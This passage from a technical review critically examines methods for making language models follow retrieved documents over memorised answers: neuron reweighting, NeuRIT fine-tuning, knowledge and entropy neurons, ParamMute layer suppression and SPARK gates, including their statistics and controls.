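This is an inference from matching scores, and it does not show which neurons matter. The default set may contain one or two very helpful neurons, or the worse sets may contain one or two harmful ones. Replacing two neurons does not always hurt, since the set from 500 examples also differs from the default by two and does slightly better. Strengthening each neuron alone, and then leaving each one out in turn, would show which ones help or harm, but Kim and Park report neither test.

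The results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct are more worrying. Lists of 20 and lists of 80 led to the same five neurons, but lists of 50 led to a different set. Accuracy on SciQ was 53.9% with the first set and 56.2% with the second, compared with 54.9% for the unedited model. It is unclear why lists of 50 would improve accuracy when both shorter and longer lists reduce it. Several neurons may have had nearly equal counts, so small changes decided which ones took the last places. Kim and Park also compared these settings on the datasets they use for their main results, without describing a separate validation set, so the reported gain on Qwen may be partly luck.

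### Stability across samples and prompts

The method is more stable when the mining sample changes but stays the same size. Kim and Park repeated the selection with nine random samples of 100 HotpotQA examples. Accuracy on HotpotQA ranged from 52.39% to 53.75%, above both the default sample (52.27%) and attribution alone (50.27%). They do not report how many neurons the nine selected sets shared, or how those sets performed on other datasets.

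A larger sample should bring the counts closer to their true values, so it is strange that 1,000 examples gave a worse result than 100. If the rule's selection converges to the attribution-only set as the sample grows, adding variability may help only when the sample is small. One run with 1,000 examples is not enough to be sure.

*RACE* (2026) gives an idea of how many examples a stable ranking needs. It scored neurons in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 378 programming problems, and measured agreement with the full ranking by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. For the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, agreement was 0.58 with 10 problems and 0.82 with 100. Two sets of five neurons that share three score 3/7, or 0.43, on the same measure. That score is only loosely comparable with the *RACE* figures, because the top 1% contains far more than five neurons,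 and in a set of five, one near-tie in the scores can make a large difference.

Changes in the text can change the rankings much more. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used attribution to find neurons that make models repeat themselves endlessly. When the same prompt produced several different loops, the overlap between the loops' top 100 neurons averaged only 0.10 in one model and 0.21 in another. The paper therefore used attribution only to suggest candidates, and chose between them by testing the edited models.

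Shi and colleagues found that two prompts share more than half of their top 300 neurons. They edit 16 or fewer, and the overlap among those could be higher or lower.

An unstable ranking can still be useful. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation produced the least stable rankings, but removing the 30% of rows it ranked highest damaged LLaMA-3.1-8B more than removing the top rows from any other method compared. Testing the edited model is a better way to judge a set of neurons than measuring the overlap between rankings.

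### Where the selected neurons are

Most of the candidates that Shi and colleagues found are in the last layers, with a smaller number in the middle. They are more concentrated in LLaMA-3-8B than in LLaMA-2-7B or LLaMA-2-13B. Shi and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA-3-8B's much larger training set, and report a similar trend across five training checkpoints of another model, Amber. Kim and Park's five neurons are in layers 13, 21, 27, 30 and 30 of a 32-layer model.

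Late layers are a plausible place for such neurons, which would then come after most of the attention heads that fetch information from the document. But the location does not show that the neurons specialise in context, because neurons in late layers also affect the output more directly, with few layers left to change what they add. Researchers have also linked the middle and late feed-forward layers to memorised facts, so context-aware neurons may sit beside the neurons that compete with them.

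### Responding to context and affecting the answer

Many neurons in late layers respond to differences in context. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared conflicts where the model's memory was right and the passage wrong with conflicts where the reverse was true. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, then used Welch's t-test to check whether its average activation differed between the two groups. Because they ran thousands of tests in each layer, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

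The table shows the average percentage of neurons that passed in each third of the model.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8 | 25.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 5.2 | 57.6 |

These figures are for models to which Li and colleagues had added small trained gates that control the feed-forward layers. The percentages across all layers were slightly higher in the original models, with 21.4% of neurons, or about 95,000, passing in Qwen3-8B.

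A neuron can pass the test with only a small difference between the two groups. Li and colleagues had 11,781 examples of one kind and 7,038 of the other for Qwen3-8B, enough for a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations between the averages to pass even after the correction. With a gap that small, the two groups' activations could overlap almost completely. The paper also reports effect sizes, but they are hard to reconcile with the test results. In the first layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the 100 largest differences average 1.53 standard deviations, which should easily be significant, yet the paper reports that 0.0% of neurons passed.

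The groups also differ in ways unrelated to conflict. SearchQA, a set of *Jeopardy!* questions paired with snippets from search results, supplies 47% of the cases where Qwen3-8B's memory was right but only 17% of those where it was wrong. The correct passages came from the datasets themselves, while the misleading ones came from a separate search. A neuron that responds to the style of a question or passage could therefore pass.

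The t-test uses only activations, so it cannot show whether a neuron changes the answer. Attribution measures that effect, and Shi et al. and Kim and Park both claim that it is unusually strong for a handful of neurons. Their random controls partly support this, since strengthening a few randomly chosen neurons does almost nothing. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers with similarly large activations. Without it, the results do not show how rare such influential neurons are.

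## Strengthening the chosen neurons

After choosing the neurons, Shi and colleagues multiply the weights $W$ of each one by the enhancement strength β:

$$\hat W=\beta W$$

They strengthen the neurons once, offline, and save the edited model. It has as many weights as before, so it answers at the same speed. The change affects every token the model reads or writes, even when the prompt contains no document. Kim and Park use the same formula.

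### Which weights to multiply

The formula is incomplete, because a neuron in a gated layer has three vectors that β could multiply: the gate vector $g_i$, the input vector $u_i$ and the output vector $v_i$. Shi and colleagues refer only to a neuron's "weights", and Kim and Park to its "corresponding FFN weight", without naming a matrix.

The choice makes an enormous difference. The neuron adds $\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u)\,v$ to the residual stream, so multiplying $v$ by 7 multiplies its contribution by exactly 7. Multiplying $u$ by 7 does the same. If β multiplies all three vectors, the contribution changes by a factor that depends on the gate input $z=x\cdot g$:

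$$\beta^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Swish}(\beta z)}{\mathrm{Swish}(z)}$$

With β = 7 and a gate input of 1, Swish rises by a factor of 9.57, from 0.731 to 6.994. The other two vectors contribute another factor of 49, for a total of about 469. The table gives the factor for each choice.

| Vectors multiplied by 7 | Gate input 1 | Gate input −1 | Gate input −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, or input only | 7 | 7 | 7 |
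| Gate only | 9.6 | 0.024 | 0.00005 |
| Gate and input | 67 | 0.17 | 0.0003 |
| All three | 469 | 1.16 | 0.002 |

Multiplying all three of a neuron's vectors by 7 increases its contribution between 343 and about 540 times when the gate input is positive. When the gate input is below about −1.02, the same edit shrinks the contribution, and at −2 it reduces it to almost zero. In the older ungated design with ReLU, multiplying both of a neuron's vectors by 7 multiplies its contribution by 49.

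Shi and colleagues also set the weights of their chosen neurons to zero, but that experiment doesn't show which vectors they edit, since zeroing any one of the three removes the neuron's contribution. Both groups more likely scale a single vector than all three, because a neuron whose contribution grew several hundred times would probably dominate the residual stream, and the edited models keep most of their general ability. Anyone reproducing either method should still check the released code, because β = 7 could mean very different edits.

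If β multiplies only the output vectors, the edited layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)+(\beta-1)\sum_{i\in S}a_i(x)\,v_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen neurons and $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$. With β = 7, the layer adds six extra copies of what each chosen neuron already contributed. In Llama-3-8B each output vector has 4,096 entries, so editing five neurons changes 20,480 of about 8 billion weights.

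*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares weight changes like this one with *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activations. For small changes, steering a gated layer's input has much the same effect as changing its gate and up projections, but it cannot reproduce a change to the down projection, which holds the output vectors. Steering after the layer can reproduce that change, but the added vector would have to vary with the input to match the sum above exactly. The small-change formula is inaccurate for a gate edit this strong. When all three vectors are multiplied by 7 and the gate input is 1, it predicts a factor of about 21, while the true factor is 469.

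### How much, and how many neurons

Attribution does not determine what β should be. In the earlier worked example, the score covered a change in activation from 0.5 to 2.5, but multiplying the output vector by 7 has the same effect as raising the activation to 17.5. The score does not measure the effect of an activation that large, so both groups chose β by trying different values.

Shi and colleagues searched strengths from 2 to 20 and set sizes from 1 to 16. If they tried every whole number, they tested 304 combinations for each model and dataset. With 14 neurons in LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy on MemoTrap rose until the strength β reached about 7 and then declined. They suggest that excessive strengthening makes the output uncontrollable or damages the model's abilities. A plausible mechanism is that LLaMA rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, so one oversized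 contribution shrinks all the others.

Kim and Park tested three strengths and two set sizes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of responses containing the correct answer.

| Neurons | β | NQ | SciQ | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.81 | 54.10 | 46.55 | 54.49 |
| 5 | 3 | 63.80 | 53.50 | 49.91 | 55.74 |
| 5 | 5 | 65.81 | 56.20 | 52.20 | 58.07 |
| 5 | 7 | 66.44 | 57.10 | 52.27 | 58.60 |
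| 15 | 3 | 63.27 | 54.00 | 49.57 | 55.61 |
| 15 | 5 | 65.67 | 58.00 | 52.66 | 58.78 |
| 15 | 7 | 66.02 | 57.70 | 52.09 | 58.60 |

They chose five neurons and β = 7, and describe performance as peaking there. But 7 is the highest strength in the table, so the true peak for five neurons could lie beyond it. On HotpotQA, raising β from 5 to 7 adds only 0.07 points, so the curve has already flattened. With 15 neurons, scores on both SciQ and HotpotQA are higher at β = 5 than at 7, and 15 neurons at β = 5 has the best average of any combination. The drop from 5 to 7 fits the formula, because more neurons add more to the stream at the same β and should reach the point of diminishing returns at a lower β.

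The differences near the top are small, and a single strength may not suit every model. Kim and Park also use β = 7 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but don't report a search over strengths for that model. The gains there are smaller, and a poor choice of β could explain some of the shortfall.

### A fixed factor also amplifies useless documents

Multiplication preserves a neuron's selectivity but does not increase it. Kim and Park's data show how selective their five neurons are. They measured the neurons' average activation on 1,000 held-out HotpotQA questions, at the last position before the answer. Each prompt contained two supporting documents, one supporting document and one distractor, or two distractors. In the table, 30@3382 means neuron 3382 in layer 30. The last column gives the activation with two distractors as a percentage of the activation with two supporting documents.

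| Neuron | Two supporting | One of each | Two distractors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30@3382 | 6.848 | 6.387 | 5.887 | 86% |
| 27@8140 | −3.373 | −3.433 | −3.513 | 104% |
| 30@5035 | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.163 | 87% |
| 21@12666 | −0.152 | −0.122 | −0.124 | 82% |
| 13@2158 | −1.568 | −1.415 | −1.170 | 75% |

For four of the five neurons, the average activation on mixed prompts falls between the other two averages, and a larger sample of 5,000 questions gave nearly the same numbers. Kim and Park conclude that the neurons respond selectively to the evidence. The averages differ, but mostly by small amounts relative to the activations. If β = 7 multiplies the output vector of neuron 30@3382, the edit adds about 41.1 times that vector when both documents support the answer and 35.3 times, or 86% as much, when neither does.

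*Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026) contrasts additive steering, which adds the same vector to every input, with scaling, which multiplies each coordinate by its own number. Reweighting neuron 30@3382 gives the same average boost across the two extreme conditions as adding 38.2 times its output vector to every prompt, and it departs from that constant by only 2.9 in either direction. For this neuron, the edit mostly adds a constant vector, with a small adjustment for the quality of the documents.

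That adjustment may still matter, because the edit widens the gap between the two conditions from 0.96 to 6.7, and later layers might use the difference. Activations may also vary much more between individual questions than these averages suggest. Replacing the edit with a constant vector of the same average size would directly test whether the adjustment matters, but Kim and Park do not report this test. If the constant vector worked just as well, the neurons' response to the documents would explain little of the benefit.

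Neuron 30@3382 also accounts for more than half of the combined size of the five activations. It therefore supplies most of what the edit adds, unless the other neurons have much longer output vectors. A small contribution can still matter if later layers are sensitive to it. The previous comparison of selection rules also suggested that one or two neurons might produce most of the effect.

### Negative activations

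Three of the five neurons have negative average activations, so the edit increases their contribution in the direction opposite to their output vectors. The sign alone has no significance, because reversing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ makes a negative activation positive without changing the model's behaviour. If the edit included the gate vector, however, the source of the negative sign would matter. An activation of −0.15, like that of 21@12666, could come from a gate input of −2, and "strengthening" all three vectors would then reduce the neuron's output to almost zero.

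Strengthening a high-scoring neuron can do harm even when β multiplies only the output vector, because reweighting pushes the activation in the same direction as the document did only if the activation and its change have the same sign. For example, if the document helped by moving neuron 27@8140 from −5 to −3.4, multiplying by 7 would take the effective activation to about −24, far below the original −5.

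Kim and Park's table has no activations for questions without documents, so it does not show whether this happens to any of the five neurons. Neuron 27@8140 is the one to check because its activation is further from zero with distractors than with supporting documents, so the edit boosts it slightly more when the documents are useless. Both groups could avoid the problem by keeping only neurons whose activation has the same sign as the change, or by using a β below 1 for the others.

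A neuron can also help by removing information. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) identifies "depletion" neurons, which remove from the residual stream the direction that their gate vector detects. Strengthening one would remove more of that direction. A neuron with a fixed output vector might weaken a memorised answer in this way, but neither group reports whether its neurons are depletion neurons.

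### Using the neurons to decide what to train

Training might teach a model to treat good and bad documents differently, which a fixed factor cannot do. NeuRIT, a method by Lee and colleagues, therefore uses context-aware neurons to choose which weights to fine-tune.

Lee and colleagues use a mining set of 389 HotpotQA questions. Each question comes with two documents, the one a search system ranked first and one it scored zero for relevance. The model receives a question, one document and a proposed answer, and must output YES or NO to indicate whether the document supports that answer. They then score each neuron by its effect on the correct label.

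This task makes the rankings hard to interpret. If relevant documents always go with YES and irrelevant ones with NO, the neurons that separate the two groups may just promote one of the words. But the paper's examples give YES as the correct label even for a passage about autism paired with a question about magazines. If the data were labelled this way and this is not an error in the appendix, both rankings favour neurons that promote YES, which would help to explain their large overlap. The top-ranked document also does not always support the answer. One example labelled YES pairs a question about which of two magazines started first with an article about a third magazine.

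The final selection contains 100 neurons for relevant documents, 100 for irrelevant ones and 30 shared between them. Lee and colleagues describe the cutoff as 130 appearances, but this cannot be right, because listing 20 neurons for each of 389 questions gives only 7,780 appearances in total, and 100 neurons with 130 appearances each would need 13,000. Perhaps they kept the top 130 neurons from each ranking, and 30 neurons appeared in both. Their thousands of initial candidates may also be appearances rather than distinct neurons. The 85% overlap given earlier would then exaggerate how many neurons the rankings share, since 30 out of 130 is only 23%.

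Training has two stages. In the first, the model reads five irrelevant documents and learns to stop without writing anything. Lee and colleagues update only the gate, up and down weights of the 100 neurons for irrelevant documents. In the second, the model reads five retrieved documents and learns to summarize only the parts relevant to the question, using examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. This stage updates the up and down weights of all 230 neurons, along with every weight in the three layers where the irrelevant and shared neurons are most concentrated (layers 29 to 31 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct). The whole process takes about 17 hours on one H200 GPU, including 4.5 hours of training.

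NeuRIT raised the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven question sets from 60.07% to 66.28%. PA-RAG, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model to prefer better answers, reached 64.15%. NeuRIT also raised the average accuracy of four other models by between 1.5 and 5.7 points. On the six question sets that both papers use, NeuRIT improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 6.6 points on average. Kim and Park's reweighting of five neurons achieved more than half of that gain, 4.1 points, without any training, although the two papers' unedited baselines differ slightly.

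The improvement also held with a different search system. Lee and colleagues mined neurons using SPLADE-v3, which matches documents to questions by weighted terms, then tested the trained model with documents from Contriever, which compares learned vectors. Accuracy averaged 67.29% on five question sets, against 60.31% for the unedited model with the same documents. This gain of 7.0 points was slightly larger than the 6.6-point gain with SPLADE-v3 on the same sets. Mining the neurons with Contriever instead made little difference, lowering the seven-set average to 65.75%.

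The method was less robust to changes in the model that wrote its training summaries. The average gain on five question sets was 4.8 points with GPT-4.1 mini's summaries but only 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-72B's. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared, although Lee and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the method does not depend on a particular summariser.

### Neurons as a guide to layers

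Lee and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives average accuracy on five question sets. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with little compute, trains small matrices added to the model.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 68.46 |
| Second stage without neuron updates | 68.20 |
| Second stage without layer updates | 61.77 |
| Random neurons, and the layers they select | 63.73 |
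| No first stage | 66.38 |
| No second stage | 61.18 |
| LoRA on the same summaries | 62.33 |
| Unedited model | 62.08 |

Updating the selected neurons in the second stage added only 0.26 points, and HotpotQA accuracy was higher without it. Updating the three layers added 6.7 points. Part of this difference is due to size, since the three layers contain about 650 million weights and the up and down vectors of the 230 neurons contain about 1.9 million. But training the neurons without the layers left the model slightly worse than before. The first stage helped only when combined with the second. Training the model only to stop when documents are irrelevant lowered accuracy, probably because it also stopped when the documents contained something useful.

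Lee and colleagues argue that the neurons are mainly useful for showing where to train. Their evidence is the random control, which selected layers by the density of randomly chosen neurons and scored 4.7 points below the full method. But if the layers are numbered from zero, as is usual, layers 29 to 31 are the last three in the model and could be chosen without scoring any neurons. Lee and colleagues do not compare their method with that approach. Qwen2.5-14B would be a better test case, because its irrelevant neurons are most concentrated around layers 32 and 33 of 48. NeuRIT improved that model by 2.6 points, but there is no control to show whether training its last three layers would have done as well.

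## Turning down the memorised answer instead

We could weaken whatever supplies the memorised answer instead of strengthening the neurons that help the model use a document. Researchers have tried weakening single neurons and whole feed-forward layers, and have trained small controls that adjust every layer at each token.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, the source of Shi and colleagues' scoring method, studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks in text. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", the researchers blanked out "Dublin" and scored each neuron at that position. There was no document to remove, so they moved each activation from zero to its normal value. They then kept only the neurons shared by most wordings of a fact, which left about four per fact.

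Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a 29% cut lowers a probability of 50% to about 36%. When the researchers instead chose neurons with large activations, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%. They also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from each neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The model then gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, but never did when they edited random neurons.

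These neurons are hard to use with retrieved documents because they are fact-specific. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. To stop a model from answering "China", a developer would have to know in advance that someone would ask about population and that the model's answer was out of date.

The researchers also tried a broader edit, zeroing the 20 neurons that appeared most often across all facts of one relation, such as people's places of birth. In four such tests, perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the targeted relation and by 1% to 10% on other relations. This kind of edit doesn't require knowledge of individual facts, but it also weakens correct memories, and there may be no document to replace them.

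### Later tests of knowledge neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, which can be mistaken for facts or grammar.

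Editing the neurons also had little effect on the model's final choices. An answer can easily remain the most probable after its probability falls by 29%. BERT chose the grammatical word in every sentence of the main test before the edit, and in 94.8% of them afterwards. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

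*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more basic problem with the attribution method. When the method was repeated on 20 prompts, in one layer of 3,072 neurons, the same neurons kept ranking highly whatever the fact. Eight of them each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. The paper argues that these neurons promote common function words and that the facts come through attention. The evidence for attention's role is weak, since disabling attention heads lowered the correct answer's probability by only 1.4 points.

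The rise of 8 points is odd, because a positive score for a neuron should mean that zeroing it alone makes the answer less likely. Either the neurons interact strongly when zeroed together, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The result also differs from the BERT result, where facts about different relations shared almost no neurons. Requiring agreement between wordings would not explain this difference, because a neuron that ranks highly for every prompt would also meet that requirement.

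Single neurons can still strongly affect what a model recalls. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond consistently to one person or thing, recording activations where the prompt mentions the name instead of where the answer begins. Suppressing one made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating one was often enough to make the model recall them. The neurons also responded when the name was misspelled or written in another language. But *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that most facts are spread over many neurons and one neuron often responds to several unrelated facts. It found that *features*, which are patterns across many neurons, were easier to interpret than single neurons.

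### Entropy neurons

*Entropy neurons* mainly change how confident the model is, whatever the answer, whereas knowledge neurons supply particular answers. Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, and researchers can find them from the model's weights without a mining set. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons also suppress copying from the prompt.

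The search uses two measures of a neuron's output vector $v_i$. The first compares $v_i$ with the vector $e_t$ that the model's final matrix uses to compute the score of each token $t$:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}_i=\mathrm{Var}_t\left[\frac{e_t\cdot v_i}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}\right]$$

If $v_i$ points towards "London" and away from "Warsaw", the variance is high, and the neuron favours some tokens over others. If $v_i$ is about equally aligned with every token, the variance is near zero.

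The second measure is how much of $v_i$ lies in directions that the final matrix almost ignores. Let the columns of $V_0$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. Then

$$\rho_i=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top}v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

which ranges from 0 to 1. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, Tighidet and colleagues counted 48 of the 2,048 dimensions as almost ignored, so a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.15. They selected neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$, which gave 12 of the 8,192 in the last layer.

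Such a neuron can affect the output because the model rescales the residual stream before applying the final matrix. Adding a large vector in a direction the matrix ignores therefore shrinks everything else. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores makes the probabilities 73% and 27%. The model becomes less certain, meaning the *entropy* of its output rises, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

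This makes entropy neurons an unlikely way to change an answer. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor cannot change which token that is. Apart from the effect of constant terms that some models add after rescaling, an entropy neuron can change the answer only if it does more than rescale the scores.

The test prompts stated something false and then repeated the start of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Tighidet and colleagues classed each answer as coming from the context, from memory or from neither. They held the 12 neurons at their average activations, so that the prompt no longer affected them, and checked which answers changed. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of 12 other neurons from the last layer. The table shows how Phi-1.5's answers changed, with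 the control averages in brackets.

| Original answer | To context (%) | To neither (%) | To memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 99.5 (99.8) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Neither | 2.5 (0.3) | 96.4 (99.5) | 1.1 (0.2) |
| Memory | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) | 99.5 (99.7) |

About 1% of all answers changed source, more than with nearly all of the random sets, so the effect is real. But most of the answers that switched to the context had previously matched neither source. Only 0.4% of memorised answers switched to the context. For example, given a prompt stating that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, Phi-1.5 changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese".

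The "neither" group may include some memorised answers. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly named Burns as the capital of Harney County, but the dataset had recorded the model's memorised answer as "Oregon", so "Burns" counted as neither. Some of the 2.5% could therefore be cases where the context displaced a memorised answer.

Results from the other models give little reason to think that these neurons protect memorised answers.

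| Model | Memory to context (%) | Control | Neither to context (%) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

In three of the five models, holding the entropy neurons fixed switched fewer memorised answers to the answer in the context than holding random neurons fixed. Mistral showed the opposite pattern. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying across a range of models, but their data support this mainly for answers that were not memorised.

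The size of the effect also depends on the value at which the neurons are held. In Llama-3-8B, holding them at the average changed the source of 0.5% of answers, holding them at the median changed 0.1%, and holding them three standard deviations above the average changed 99.5%. The last result probably reflects how badly an extreme value disrupts the model more than what the neurons normally do.

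### Removing whole feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, avoid having to find the right neurons by suppressing whole feed-forward layers. To choose the layers, they compute an *activation ratio*, the share of a layer's $d$ neurons with a positive activation $a_i$:

$$R=\frac{1}{d}\,\#\{i: a_i>0\}$$

They averaged this ratio over the tokens of each response, then compared responses that contradict a passage ("unfaithful" responses) with responses that agree with it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio was higher for unfaithful responses in a group of middle-to-late layers. Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the model.

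Huang and colleagues interpret a high ratio as heavy use of memorised knowledge, but the way they labelled responses makes this doubtful. They asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept the most common answer if it appeared at least three times. Two other language models then judged whether that answer conflicted with the passage, which made it "unfaithful", or agreed with it, which made it "faithful". Both kinds of response came from memory, so the difference in activation may reflect whether the memory was right or wrong rather than how much the model relied on it.

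The ratio is also hard to interpret in a gated layer, where the sign of an activation can be arbitrary. The paper's formula is for the older ungated design. Counting positive gate inputs would make more sense, but the paper does not specify which value it uses for Llama.

The correlation between the ratio and unfaithfulness was statistically significant in the selected layers. However, the dataset has roughly 32,000 labelled responses, so even a correlation of about 0.01 would pass the usual 5% threshold.

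The ratio can still be tested as a way to choose layers, whatever it measures. Huang and colleagues took the eight layers with the largest gaps and multiplied their activations by a constant between 0 and 1. The best value was 0, which removes those layers' contributions entirely. In Llama-3-8B, this sets 114,688 neurons to zero, a quarter of the total. The change made unfaithful answers less probable, as intended. Its effect on faithful answers is unclear because the appendix describes it as an improvement in one place and a mild deterioration in another.

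The second step trains the model to use passages with the eight layers still switched off. One part of the training objective rewards the correct answer $y^*$ given the question $q$ and passage $c$. The other penalises the model unless the passage makes that answer much more likely:

$$\big[\gamma-\log P(y^*\mid q,c)+\log P(y^*\mid q)\big]_+$$

The brackets mean that negative values count as zero. The margin $\gamma$ rises from 1 to 5 during training, and at 5 the penalty disappears only when the passage makes the answer at least about 148 times as likely as it is without the passage. A model can meet this target by using the passage better or by becoming worse at answering without it, so the training may suppress memory.

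### What suppression adds

In the main test, CoFaithfulQA, the model's memorised answer to each question contradicts a correct passage. The questions come from six datasets. *Context recall* measures how often the response contains the passage's answer, and *memory recall* how often it contains the memorised one. The table shows averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All rows include the training step unless stated otherwise.

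| Version | Context recall (%) | Memory recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Eight selected feed-forward layers removed | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Same, without training | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Attention removed in the same eight layers | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Attention and feed-forward both removed | 62.52 | 6.03 |
| Individual weights removed | 68.71 | 6.67 |
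| Random feed-forward layers removed | 67.65 | 7.20 |

Either removing the layers or training the model achieves most of the improvement on its own. Once the model is trained, removing the layers raises context recall by only 0.07 points, although it also lowers memory recall by 0.83 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with passages averaged 67.8% context recall and 6.8% memory recall, so the full method's advantage over a standard approach is modest.

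The choice of layers matters, since the trained model did slightly worse on both measures with random layers removed than with none removed. Huang and colleagues also conclude that feed-forward layers matter more for memory than attention does. That comparison favours their method, because they chose the eight layers by feed-forward activity and then removed attention from those layers. The attention heads that retrieve memorised answers could be in other layers.

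With the eight layers removed, the model scored only 9.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without documents, compared with 64.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Restoring the layers at test time brought the score back to 63.7%. A developer could therefore switch them off only for questions with documents, but a question may need both a document and some arithmetic. Removing more layers reduced memory recall further, but context recall fell sharply when ten were removed.

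The model still gave some memorised answers without eight of its layers. Huang and colleagues examined 50 errors and attributed 11 to the model's memory. They then had the model answer each of those 11 questions five times, and on eight of them it gave the same wrong answer every time.

CoFaithfulQA cannot show whether suppressing memory does harm when the passage is wrong, because its main test includes only questions where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. A method that always followed the passage would get a perfect score.

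### A gate for every layer

Li and colleagues designed SPARK to handle both kinds of conflict. It has some of the same authors as *ParamMute*. SPARK adds a small *gate* to every feed-forward layer, which reads the residual stream $h$ and sets a multiplier $m$ for the layer's output:

$$m=\frac{2}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+m\,\mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Training changes only a vector $w$ and a number $b$ in each layer. Both start at zero, which makes $m=1$ and leaves the model unchanged. The multiplier is 1.46 when $w\cdot h+b$ is 1 and 0.54 when it is −1, which raises or lowers the layer's contribution by 46%. Because $h$ differs from token to token, the same layer can contribute more at one token and less at the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gates have 131,104 trainable parameters in total, about 0.0016% of the model's size.

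The correct multipliers are unknown, so Li and colleagues train the gates by reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer earns up to one point for following the required format and one for matching the reference. Two penalties discourage large gate parameters and large departures from the original model's output.

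The training set contains only questions that the model answers consistently without a document. If its answer is wrong, the prompt contains a passage that supports the right one. If its answer is right, the prompt contains a misleading passage, and the model has to keep its own answer. The two cases are almost equally common.

Many of the "misleading" passages are merely irrelevant. Li and colleagues chose retrieved passages that resembled the question but did not contain the memorised answer. In one example, the question is which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about a different footballer, Peter Ford. A model can learn to fall back on memory when the passage contains no answer without learning to recognise a false answer.

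SPARK's main results are F1 scores averaged over six question sets. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model with documents | 56.02 | 75.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.53 | 75.23 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 62.13 | 75.37 |
| SPARK | 66.96 | 75.94 |

Knowledgeable-R1 is another reinforcement-learning method. Li and colleagues also tested Shi and colleagues' neuron reweighting, which scored below the unedited model at both model sizes. SPARK had the best average at both sizes, but its gain over the unedited model was 10.9 points on the small model and 0.9 on the larger one. They did not compare SPARK with *ParamMute*.

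SPARK did not make Qwen3-8B follow correct documents more often. When the model's memory was wrong and the document right, the average over the six sets was 66.1 both before and after training. When the memory was right and the document misleading, the average rose from 40.5 to 52.0, so on this model SPARK mostly helped keep correct memorised answers rather than suppress wrong ones.

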